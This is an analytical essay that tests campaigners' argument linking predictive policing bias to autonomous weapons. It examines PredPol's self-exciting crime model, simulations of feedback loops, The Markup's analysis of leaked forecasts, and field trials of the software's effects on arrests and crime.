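# PredPol, biased predictive policing and the case against autonomous weapons

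## What the campaigners argue

Predictive policing uses data and statistical models to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Place-based prediction forecasts locations. PredPol, an American place-based program that its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021, marked boxes of 500 by 500 feet on a map of an officer's beat. It became one of the most widely used products of its kind in the United States. Person-based prediction scores or lists individuals by their supposed risk of committing or suffering crime. Critics usually attack both together, as Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* (2025) does in its survey of European police forces.

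Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human approval. Its sensors pick up heat, shape, weight or movement, and software compares the readings with a target profile, the pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. If the readings match, the weapon fires. The person who activated it may not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where. A decision-support system, by contrast, recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the final decision.

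Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of civil society groups that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. It had about 160 member organisations in 2020 and 270 by April 2025. It wants to keep machines from killing on their own in policing and border control as well as in warfare. Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015) had already warned diplomats in Geneva of the weapons' "insidious creep into policing". Once campaigners expected police to use the weapons, they had an obvious reason to look for evidence in the technology police already had.

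### Who makes the comparison, and in what words

On an undated web page about race, Stop Killer Robots calls predictive policing "a current example of racist technology that perpetuates structural and institutional violence". The campaign argues that police use crime statistics to pick out "high crime" neighbourhoods, which are often poor areas where Black people and other people of colour live, and that the residents then face more police, rougher policing and more criminalisation. It says that with artificial intelligence, the same biases will reproduce these inequalities on a far larger scale, up to and including "biased killings".

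The wording dates from August 2020 or earlier, because *Smashing the Patriarchy* (Conway, 2020), a report for a member organisation of the campaign, quotes a phrase from it and attributes it to Hayley Ramsay-Jones. Ramsay-Jones, of the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, also wrote a chapter on racism and intersectionality (the way different forms of oppression combine) for Stop Killer Robots. The chapter gives the fullest account of how the harm is supposed to arise. Crime happens everywhere, Ramsay-Jones writes, but police patrol communities of colour more heavily, so they arrest more people there and flag more of them as "persons of interest", and the cycle continues. This is a version of the feedback loop in which predictions send police to a place, police record more crime there, and those records raise the next prediction. Ramsay-Jones adds that a biased program can produce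 more discriminatory cases than a few prejudiced officers, because it can produce them wherever police install it.

Stop Killer Robots uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data and then using that data to make decisions that harm them. In the campaign's *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), Catherine Connolly ranks the results by severity. An algorithm may give a student an unfair grade, refuse someone a mortgage or wrongly flag a welfare claimant for fraud. In policing and criminal justice, face recognition, predictive policing and sentencing software can lead to wrongful arrest and imprisonment. Autonomous weapons are at "the severe end of the scale" because the automated harm is injury or death. Connolly grants that turning information about people into data "is not always problematic".

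Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is more guarded. The organisation argues that if certain groups are overrepresented in databases of combatants or criminals, this "might" bias an AI-equipped weapon towards targeting people of colour, "analogous to the disproportionate targeting of people of color by predictive policing models". The comparison takes up one sentence in a long chapter on discrimination, and most of the evidence around it concerns face and speech recognition.

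Ray Acheson directs Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which joined the campaign at its founding. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, given at the United Nations in October, Acheson (2025) said that programs of this kind determine who counts as a criminal by "racial profiling", by place and by social and economic standing. This misdescribes PredPol's inputs, which are the type, place and time of reported crimes. Any racial bias in its forecasts must come from those records.

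None of these campaigners names PredPol when making the comparison, and none uses the phrase "data-driven violence". The closest is Ramsay-Jones's "data-driven, predictive policing". Their argument is about a class of technology that includes PredPol.

Much of their evidence also comes from elsewhere. Ramsay-Jones cites a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into the risk scores that American courts use, tests of commercial face analysis software, and several gang databases. Human Rights Watch reports that in the face analysis tests, one program got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong more than 20% of the time and two others more than 34%, while none had an error rate above 0.8% for light-skinned men. For the sentence on policing, Connolly cites the same ProPublica investigation and wrongful arrests that followed face recognition matches. Acheson also cites ProPublica,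 along with a general explainer on predictive policing.

The figures measure different things. The face analysis tests show unequal error rates, meaning that a system misidentifies members of one group more often than members of another. A place-based forecast identifies nobody, so it cannot fail in that way. The New York gang database, in which 99% of the entries are people of colour, shows unequal exposure, meaning that police direct attention or force at one group out of proportion to its share of the population. That alone does not establish unfairness, because the groups might differ in conduct. Unwarranted disparity is the part of unequal exposure that real differences in crime or conduct do not explain. Ramsay-Jones comes closest to showing unwarranted disparity with London's Gangs Matrix, a police list of almost 4,000 people. Black people made up 78% of the list but, on the police's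 own figures, only 27% of those responsible for violent offences. The comparison is telling, though violent offending is an imperfect measure of gang membership. It also concerns a list of named people rather than a map of places where crime is forecast.

### The argument in four premises

No single campaigner sets the whole case out in order. Put together from their texts, it runs like this:

1. Predictive policing produces unwarranted disparity and can amplify it.
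2. This is a serious harm, on one scale with physical violence.
3. Autonomous weapons that target people would rely on similar data and similar processing.
4. No person would be in a position to catch the error, and the harm would be lethal.

Therefore such weapons would discriminate, and states should ban them.

The inference from civilian to military technology is older than most of these texts. The roboticist Noel Sharkey made it in 2018 in *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. He listed predictive policing, insurance, hiring and bail among the areas where automated decisions were already doing injustice, and asked why anyone should expect data for targeting to be cleaner. The campaign's research project, Automated Decision Research, later turned this into a principle. Its *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions*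 (2022) reviewed the AI policies of forty states and argued that their worries about civilian systems "should be taken as validation" for parallel worries about military ones. This argument supports the worry, because a government concerned about biased loan software has conceded that bias is a general risk of automated decisions, but it does not show that any particular weapon would be biased.

Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) is the most developed statement of the third premise, that the data and processing are similar. The organisation argues that identifying, selecting and attacking targets all depend on large quantities of personal data, much of it from surveillance. In its account, bias can enter through training data that is poor or overrepresents some groups or areas, and can also emerge in use, as the system takes in feedback from its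 surroundings. Privacy International does not mention predictive policing by name, but like Ramsay-Jones it describes skewed records followed by a feedback loop. It also sees the weapons as part of a trend, since the attacks of September 2001, towards predictive surveillance that picks out suspects and targets.

The campaigners' fourth premise is that autonomous weapons would be worse than anything the police now have. Human Rights Watch concedes that people who operate weapons are biased too, but argues that an operator may recognise a biased output and override it, and that courts can hold an operator to account. Without an operator to step in, a system could keep repeating its error, or enlarge it as new skewed data came in. Sharkey adds that a killing cannot be reversed, whereas someone who suffers discrimination from a civilian system can at least go to court to try to get the decision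 overturned.

The treaty that Human Rights Watch proposes is narrower than the slogan "ban killer robots" suggests. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. An argument about racial bias supports the first prohibition but has little relevance to a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

The campaign also makes an argument that does not depend on bias. Human Rights Watch holds that killing by target profile violates human dignity even if the weapon never makes a mistake, because a machine cannot grasp the worth of the life it takes. This is the deeper objection behind the term digital dehumanisation. No study of crime forecasts could confirm or refute it, so someone could reject all four premises above and still support the ban.

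### Is a patrol forecast a form of violence?

The second premise is odd, and the campaigners spend little time defending it. *Artificial Intelligence Is Being Weaponised* (Varella, 2025), an article for WILPF, puts predictive policing under the heading "AI as means to violence", a few paragraphs before weapons that kill. Stop Killer Robots uses the more careful phrase "structural and institutional violence". Structural violence is a term from peace research for harm that social arrangements do to people without anyone physically attacking them.

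The word draws attention to the link between forecasts and force. Police carry weapons and have legal authority to use them, so a program that determines where they spend their time also has some influence on where they use force. Calling a forecast "just a map" leaves that out. The word also captures the harm that builds up from many small encounters, even if none is an outrage in itself. Statewatch lists surveillance, questioning, identity checks and stop and search among the consequences of predictions and profiles in Europe. A person who goes through these every month because of their address has a real grievance, even if no officer ever hits them.

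But calling predictive policing "violence" also obscures the steps between a forecast and any harm. A forecast marks a box on a map, an officer chooses to drive there and to stop someone, and the stop goes well or badly. How often a forecast leads to violence is an empirical question, and using the word presumes the answer. In an autonomous weapon, a match leads directly to force. A patrol can also benefit the people who live in the box if it deters a burglary, and they may want it there, whereas a weapon offers its target no such benefit.

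The campaigners also blur the distinction between places and people. Ramsay-Jones reports that people in gang databases face higher bail, heavier charges and, if they are immigrants, possible deportation. Those consequences fall on particular people whom police have put on a list, while the effects of living in a box that PredPol marks are much more diffuse. Calling both "violence" obscures that difference.

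The campaigners are also somewhat unclear about which scale they mean. Connolly's runs from mild harm to severe harm. Isabelle Jones, writing as the campaign's outreach manager in *Digital Dehumanisation* (2021), instead puts weapons at the far end of "a spectrum of increasing automation", and mentions predictive policing as one of the technologies that lead there. Something can easily rank high on one scale and low on the other. A loan refusal can be fully automated and do modest harm, while a police shooting is lethal and may involve no software. PredPol is low on the scale of automation, since an officer reads the map and decides what to do. Its position on the scale of harm depends on what officers then did.

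Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all such rankings. The organisation argues that even within the military, uses of AI "raise distinct legal and humanitarian concerns and … call for distinct responses". Predictive policing software differs from an autonomous weapon more than most of these military uses differ from each other.

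The argument loses less than one might expect without the second premise. If predictive policing discriminates, and weapons would work from similar data with nobody to correct them, then the weapons would discriminate lethally, whether or not a patrol counts as violence. The premise explains why a disarmament campaign cares about police software, but it gives no additional reason to expect a weapon to be biased. A sceptic who objects only to the word "violence" has therefore not yet answered the campaigners.

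### The same mechanism, or the same institutions

The campaigners make two different predictions in these texts without clearly separating them. The first is that skewed records will again produce skewed targeting, which will produce more skewed records. Human Rights Watch makes this kind of claim in its "analogous" sentence. The second is that the same institutions will use the new weapons on the people they already treat worst. Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer whom Human Rights Watch cites, argues that one has to ask who the victims and perpetrators would be. States that already use lethal force disproportionately against communities of colour will often be the ones with the weapons. Acheson made the same point in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), predicting that the rich within countries will use military AI "against their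 own poor", including through policing and border enforcement.

The institutional claim does not depend on the software being biased. According to Varella, Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International says that a tool could be 99.9% accurate and still do discriminatory harm when used by a police force that targets Black and Brown communities. Suppose the tool makes one error per thousand scans for everyone, and police scan one group ten times as often as another of the same size. The first group then suffers ten times as many errors, and ten times as much scrutiny from the scans that work properly.

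The two claims call for different evidence. Studies of PredPol can test the mechanism, at least for patrol forecasts. Testing the institutional claim would mean looking at whom police and armies stop, search and shoot now, with or without software. Better data might repair a biased target profile, but it would not stop a government from pointing an accurate weapon at a minority, so the institutional claim is harder to answer with engineering. That claim also applies to rifles, so a campaigner who relies on it has to explain what the autonomous weapon adds. One answer is the fourth premise, that a soldier or officer can refuse.

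Acheson also raises the possibility that the bias is "not a mistake at all", because someone could deliberately program a weapon to seek people with certain markers of identity. This possibility fits neither claim neatly, and research on PredPol has little bearing on it, because the campaigners' case against predictive policing concerns bias that can arise without anyone intending it.

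## How bias can arise in PredPol's forecasts

As PredPol (2019) pointed out in a blog post, the software uses no information about suspects or who lives in a neighbourhood. Bias can still enter its forecasts because the crime records may misstate where crime happens, and because patrols that follow the forecasts may change what goes into the records next.

### From crime records to boxes on a map

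The developers borrowed their model from seismology. Earthquakes strike a region at some steady rate, and each one makes aftershocks likelier for a while. Burglary has a similar pattern, because one break-in raises the risk of another nearby soon afterwards. In the version that Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, the software divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres, roughly the 500-foot boxes that officers see. For each box it estimates

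$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box *n* at time *t*, say in crimes per day. The background rate μₙ is the box's steady level of crime. The sum runs over every earlier recorded crime in the box, and tₙⁱ is the time of the *i*-th one. The number θ is the expected number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how fast that effect fades, so 1/ω is the average delay before a follow-on crime.

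In an invented example, the background rate is 0.02 crimes a day (about seven a year), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 0.018, which nearly doubles the expected rate. A burglary thirty days ago adds only about 0.001.

In the Los Angeles trials, the software re-estimated all these quantities every day from the previous 365 days of records. It then ranked the boxes and put the top twenty on a map for each shift. Each box's background rate comes from its own recorded crime, so a box with many records in the past year can keep a high score through a quiet week. In one division, 62% of a day's boxes were still on the map thirty days later, compared with 3% of the boxes that human analysts chose.

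The map shows only the top twenty boxes. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, points out in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018) that a few extra records can therefore lift a box from rank twenty-one onto the map, but change nothing for a box that is always near the top.

### Records that misstate where crime happens

Police never hear about most crime. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) cites federal figures for 2020 in which victims reported 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes. White victims of violence report less often than Black or Latino victims, and people earning $50,000 or more report crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. If those national patterns hold within a city, police following a forecast based only on victims'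 reports would send somewhat too many patrols to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods, relative to the crime there.

Forecasts can also underestimate crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing Systems* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. The forecasts placed fewer hot spots in districts where residents reported less, regardless of the real level of crime. A neighbourhood where people have given up on calling the police would therefore get too little protection, which is a different injustice from the one the campaigners describe.

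Officers also introduce errors, which Brantingham argues can lower or raise the forecast depending on whether they are dealing with a victim or a suspect. When a Black victim reports a burglary, a prejudiced officer may record it as vandalism or discourage the report altogether, which lowers the forecast for that box. If the same officer catches a Black suspect trespassing and records a burglary, the forecast rises. Brantingham hypothesizes that prejudice removes more records than it adds, because police learn of most crimes from the public.

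To see how much such errors matter, Brantingham simulated a sequence of 620 crimes, randomly removed or added between 2% and 20%, and fitted the model again. Removing crimes mostly changed the estimates no more than ordinary chance did until about 20% were gone, but adding them became a concern above 5%. These results offer limited reassurance about bias, because prejudice can keep moving a box's score in the same direction, while chance raises it one month and lowers it the next. Brantingham also spread the errors evenly over time, left out feedback, and acknowledged that clustered errors might give quite different results.

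### The feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls

Even a perfectly fair officer can perpetuate bias in crime records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed this with an urn model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every past crime record in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The other area gains no ball, because no officer was there to record a crime. The model assumes that the officer discovers crime at exactly the true local rate.

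Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 records in A and 40 in B. The officer goes to A on about 60% of days and makes about 60% of new discoveries there. The new records have about the same split as the old ones, so no one could tell from them that the two areas have equal crime. If the officer had tossed a coin each morning to choose an area, the new records would have split evenly and the old imbalance would have faded.

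The long-run share of patrols in A is a random draw from a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls, the average share is 60% and about 95% of outcomes lie between 50% and 69%. With 6 and 4, the average is the same, but that range widens to between 30% and 86% because a few chance discoveries early on have a larger effect. So with equal crime, the loop on average preserves the inherited disparity without enlarging it.

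The result is very different when the areas have unequal crime rates. Suppose police find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get about 52% of the visits. In the urn, B's share eventually goes to 100%, because a visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball than a visit to A, and each ball added for B makes the next visit to B more likely. This happens even if A starts with a 60:40 lead.

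This can take a very long time, though. By a rough calculation with those numbers, B draws level only after about 65,000 visits, or nearly 180 years at one visit a day. The process is faster when the areas differ more in crime, each visit yields more discoveries, or old balls are removed sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and removed old balls at a rate of 1% a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols shifted towards the one of two areas with more crime until it received all of them, although it had only 56.7% of the pair's crime.

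Residents' reports can weaken the feedback loop because people report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and discoveries equal weight, their Oakland urn model no longer sent all patrols to one area, but it still settled on the wrong split. In the 10% and 11% example, their formula gives B about 54% of patrols, slightly more than the correct 52%. If both areas have equal crime, the formula implies that accurate reports eventually bring a 60:40 split back to 50:50.

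That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues suspected made their results look better than they should. They also simulated a year of PredPol's own algorithm 300 times. The share of patrols varied widely between runs, and the algorithm seemed to remain vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

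Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If police make 60% of their visits to A, the department drops 60% of the crimes officers discover there and 40% of those they discover in B. Out of 100 visits, the department then keeps 24 visits' worth of discoveries from A (60 × 0.4) and 24 from B (40 × 0.6), so equal crime produces equal records. It keeps all reports from residents. A department could do this before sending its records to the company, without changing the software, but it would need to know which records came from officers. With the correction, the simulated PredPol fluctuated around the right split. They warn that the method may fail if reports and discoveries do not track real crime.

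### Oakland's drug records

The best-known simulation of PredPol appeared in *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), a year before the urn model. Lum and Isaac, two researchers associated with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), wanted to compare police records with an independent measure of crime. They chose drug crime because a national health survey collects data on drug use. They applied the survey results to a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics and estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

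Lum and Isaac's estimates spread drug use fairly evenly across Oakland, but the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in each group. If the estimates are right, this disparity is unwarranted and comes from skewed records alone, before any feedback.

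To model the feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted squares grew over the year. Because the 20% was assumed, the exercise demonstrates the feedback loop but doesn't measure its strength.

The survey locates drug users by where they live, which is a weakness because police may find them, or their dealers, somewhere else. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. That makes home addresses a reasonable proxy, and I would not expect the remaining mismatch to explain a 200-fold gap.

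### Does it matter who reported the crime?

In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the Oakland model hypothetical because PredPol did not forecast drug crime, did not use arrests, and was not in use in Oakland. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that its data came from "the victims themselves". If that were true of every record, the feedback loop would be much weaker, because burglary victims can call the police whether or not officers are patrolling their street.

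This is a strong reply for burglary and car theft, the crimes that PredPol forecast in the Los Angeles trials. Oakland's two-to-one ratio can't be assumed to hold for them. Lum answers that the Oakland data included incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and that any source of records will be uneven. Both points are fair, but neither shows that burglary records are nearly as skewed as drug records, which depend much more on where police choose to look.

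The company's claim does not match what police departments did. The Markup found that four jurisdictions used PredPol to forecast drug crimes between 2018 and 2021: Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois, Piscataway in New Jersey and Clovis in California. MacDonald said the company told clients to leave out offences that have no clear victim and involve officers' discretion, but left the choice to them. Piscataway's police chief did not recall any such instruction. The automatic feeds also included incidents that officers had reported. The deputy chief in Elgin, Illinois, said that the algorithm used emergency calls as well as incidents that led to arrests at a housing complex, some of them for trespassing.

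Lum and Isaac add, in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, that police in Kent, England, used PredPol for nuisance crimes, where officers also have wide discretion. The rival product HunchLab was stricter. According to The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020), it left out drug crimes and prostitution and spread its forecasts across a city so that patrols would not concentrate in one neighbourhood.

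### Baltimore: fairer on average, but getting worse

In a simulation of Baltimore published in February 2026, Semsar and colleagues compared a version of PredPol with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which smooths past crimes into a density map without giving recent ones extra weight. They made one map from the past month of records and another from the past year. The urn and Oakland studies had not compared PredPol with the methods police would otherwise use.

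The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day an algorithm assigned officers to neighbourhoods, and the simulation then used real crimes from the city's database as the crimes that occurred there. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, two had a 75% chance, and so on. Only crimes that officers detected or residents reported went into the records for the next day. The researchers ran eight scenarios twenty times each, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the chance that residents reported a crime (zero or 40%), and the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults).

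PredPol did well on average, detecting the largest share of crime in seven of the eight scenarios. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five scenarios when measured by average police share, and in six when measured by police relative to crime. But it tended to become less fair as the days went by.

| Scenarios, out of eight, in which fairness worsened over time | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
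|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness across all neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most measures, although racial gaps in police share usually grew faster under the one-month map. By the last day, the one-year map had become the most accurate method in six scenarios. A short pilot could therefore lead a city to overrate PredPol.

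The direction of the bias was less predictable than the campaigners' account suggests. With data on aggravated assaults alone, PredPol drifted towards Black neighbourhoods. With data on all crimes, it drifted towards White ones in most scenarios, and over-policed places such as Mount Vernon and Canton. The racial gap also shrank in some cases. In each of these, patrols had started out concentrated on one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would have closed and then reopened in the opposite direction, but they did not run the simulation long enough to find out.

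Their fairness scores are seriously limited because the simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. If the database already exaggerates crime in Black neighbourhoods, a forecast that reproduces the exaggeration will count as fair. The Baltimore results therefore provide evidence about the bias that the loop adds, but little about the bias in the original records.

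### Patrols that deter crime

In all of these simulations of the loop, officers go wherever the forecast sends them, and their patrols never prevent a crime. Real officers may ignore the map, or park in the box and do paperwork, as officials in some cities told The Markup. And PredPol's purpose was to deter crime. If a patrol car deters a burglar, the box produces fewer victims' reports and falls in the ranking, so the forecast partly corrects itself. If the officers instead stop people for minor offences, and the department feeds those incidents back into the software, the box rises in the ranking.

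Which effect is larger depends on the crimes a department chooses to forecast and on what its officers do when they arrive. A simulation can show that a feedback loop is possible without any prejudiced officer and that discovered crime strengthens it, but measuring the loop in a real city requires that city's records of who reported each incident and where officers spent their time. Only one of the 38 agencies in The Markup's investigation supplied more than a few days of data on when officers were in the boxes.

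## What happened where police used the software

In 2020, Gizmodo found real PredPol forecasts on the open web. A page on the Los Angeles Police Department's site linked to a server that PredPol had left without a password. The server held maps for 70 jurisdictions, including one where a client was forecasting oil theft in Venezuela and another where a client was forecasting protests in Bahrain. The Markup, working with Gizmodo, kept the American city and county agencies with at least six months of data and discarded forecasts from outside the dates when each agency used the software. That left 5.9 million forecasts for 38 jurisdictions between February 2018 and January 2021.

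### Where the boxes fell

The reporters matched each forecast to its census block group, an area with 600 to 3,000 residents. They ranked each jurisdiction's block groups by number of forecasts, then compared the residents of the top 5% and the bottom 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction.

In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction overall. The share of Black residents was larger in 25 jurisdictions, the share of Latino residents in 21, and the share of White residents in 8. In 28 jurisdictions, the least-targeted areas were Whiter than average. Households earning under $45,000 made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions, and households earning over $200,000 did so in 8.

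In one extreme contrast reported by The Markup, PredPol made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for a low-income housing complex of 111 units in Elgin, Illinois, and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. Across whole cities, forecasts were much less closely tied to who lived in an area. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median correlation between an area's forecasts and its population was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for low-income households.

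A block group is much larger than a PredPol box, so the reporters also looked at single blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In about two-thirds of these block groups, the most-targeted blocks had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the block group as a whole. The block-group comparison may understate the disparity, although these 135 were only 2% of the total. The comparison is misleading in a different way in places such as Farmers Branch, Texas, where many forecasts fell on shopping-centre car parks in affluent White areas, but the reporters counted them as targeting nearby residents.

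PredPol's founders had found a similar disparity in a 2018 study. They calculated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrolling as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They also devised a version that spread patrols more evenly but predicted crime less accurately. The company did not adopt this version or send the study to its police clients. MacDonald, the chief executive, said the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

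### Did crime justify the extra boxes?

MacDonald gave the reporters the same defence for the 38 jurisdictions, that residents reported more crime in the areas with more boxes. He also called the data "erroneous" because it included forecasts that the company had generated for about 20 departments after they stopped using the software, but the reporters had already removed those. They kept some duplicate forecasts for Jacksonville, Texas, created because the department had set up too many shifts, since the police there had received them.

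His main point, that the forecasts can't show unwarranted disparity, is harder to dismiss. They do show unequal exposure, at least on paper, because officers who followed the maps would have spent more time in Black, Latino and poor neighbourhoods than population alone would imply. But suppose two neighbourhoods have the same population and one gets twice as many boxes. It may have twice as many burglaries, or the same number of burglaries and twice as many reports. The forecasts would be the same in both cases. To tell which was true, the reporters needed a local measure of crime that did not come from the police, such as a survey of victims, and they had none.

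MacDonald's defence also has a gap, because the software ranks boxes instead of allocating patrols in proportion to crime. If every box in one neighbourhood has 10% more burglary than every box in another, the first neighbourhood can fill the whole list. The extra crime explains the higher ranking but hardly explains why that neighbourhood gets all the patrols.

Surveys of drug use provide an independent measure of drug offences, as in the Oakland simulation. In Piscataway, New Jersey, PredPol made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences, and police arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the White rate. But two of the four jurisdictions that forecast drug crime, Piscataway and Boone County, were among ten where the forecasts did not follow the usual pattern by race and income. Many of Piscataway's boxes were for traffic offences on main roads. Drug forecasts therefore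 cannot explain the general pattern.

Eleven departments supplied records of about 270,000 arrests. In all eleven jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. But arrest rates in those areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. The software seems to have pointed officers to places where they were already making arrests, and there is no visible sign that it led to more arrests.

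Plainfield, New Jersey, shows that such figures are easy to misread. Police there used force nearly twice as often per resident in the most-targeted areas as in the city overall. Plainfield officials later told The Markup that they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols. If so, the forecasts targeted areas where police were already using more force and did not cause the difference.

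### Software against human analysts in Los Angeles

An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately drew maps with twenty boxes per shift to forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know that there were two sources. The trial covered 510 days.

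| Division (analyst days / software days) | Black and Latino share of all arrests | Arrests inside the boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80% / 80% | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 72% / 72% | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 96% / 97% | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

The shares count only arrests of Black, Latino and White people, and the North Hollywood arrest counts are adjusted for its smaller number of software days. The racial mix of arrests was almost the same under both maps. This is good evidence that switching from analysts to PredPol did not greatly change whom the police arrested across a division. It is weaker evidence about the boxes, because roughly 94% of arrests on software days happened outside them. Inside the Southwest boxes, the Black share of arrests was 76% on software days and 70% on analyst days. Chance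 could easily produce that difference, though a larger trial might have confirmed it.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the software. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasting, since the software's boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were level or lower. Adjusting for crime is reasonable but imperfect, because the crime count covered all of the department's crime types, presumably including offences that officers discovered themselves. An officer who searches someone and finds drugs adds to both arrests and crimes, so the ratio could stay flat while enforcement increased.

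They also acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether the arrests were biased. If analysts already sent officers to the wrong neighbourhoods, or officers already arrested Black and Latino people too readily, software that did the same would pass the test. The data did not cover stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The result applies to burglary and vehicle crime; for offences where officers have more discretion, they write, "pessimism may be warranted".

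### Boxes that officers saw and boxes they did not

The Los Angeles officers had boxes to patrol every day, so the trial could not show whether a box changes how officers treat the people inside it. The economist Jabri (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Policing*, using data from an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes behind their daytime PredPol maps. The system kept generating the old maps, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes officers had seen with similar boxes they never saw, adjusting for each box's crime history.

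When officers received a box, serious property and violent crime there fell from an average of about nine incidents per thousand boxes per shift to about six. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes. This is the best evidence that PredPol patrols could protect residents, and it supports the company's argument that withholding them does harm.

The effects on arrests differed by race, however. Arrests for serious violent crime fell for White people but not for Black people. In traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion, arrests of Black people rose and those of White people showed no clear change. Jabri reads this as a sign that officers enforce the law more unequally inside a box. For violent crime, at least, patrols may instead have deterred White offenders more, which would have widened the disparity without any increase in arrests of Black people. The racial gap for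 violent crime was only marginally significant within the boxes, though it was clearer once Jabri included the surrounding area. The rise in traffic arrests was also only marginally significant, and Jabri had no location data for patrol cars.

The study also provides some field evidence on the feedback loop. Serious crime fell in the boxes while calls about gunshots rose, and the department used both in its forecasts, so the feedback can apparently push forecasts up and down at the same time.

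Jabri's results do not contradict the Los Angeles trial, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Los Angeles trial is more useful to a city choosing between software and its own analysts, while Jabri's study is more useful for deciding whether to send officers to forecast boxes at all.

### How often was the software right?

The developers' earlier paper, by Mohler and colleagues, reported that the software predicted crime more accurately than analysts did in the Los Angeles trial and in a companion test in Kent, England. On days when officers in the Southwest division of Los Angeles did not have the software's map, its boxes contained 4.7% of the targeted crimes. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on comparable days, and random boxes would have contained about 1%. In the Maidstone division of Kent, where the boxes covered only 0.11% of the land, the figures were 9.8% for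 the software and 6.8% for the analyst.

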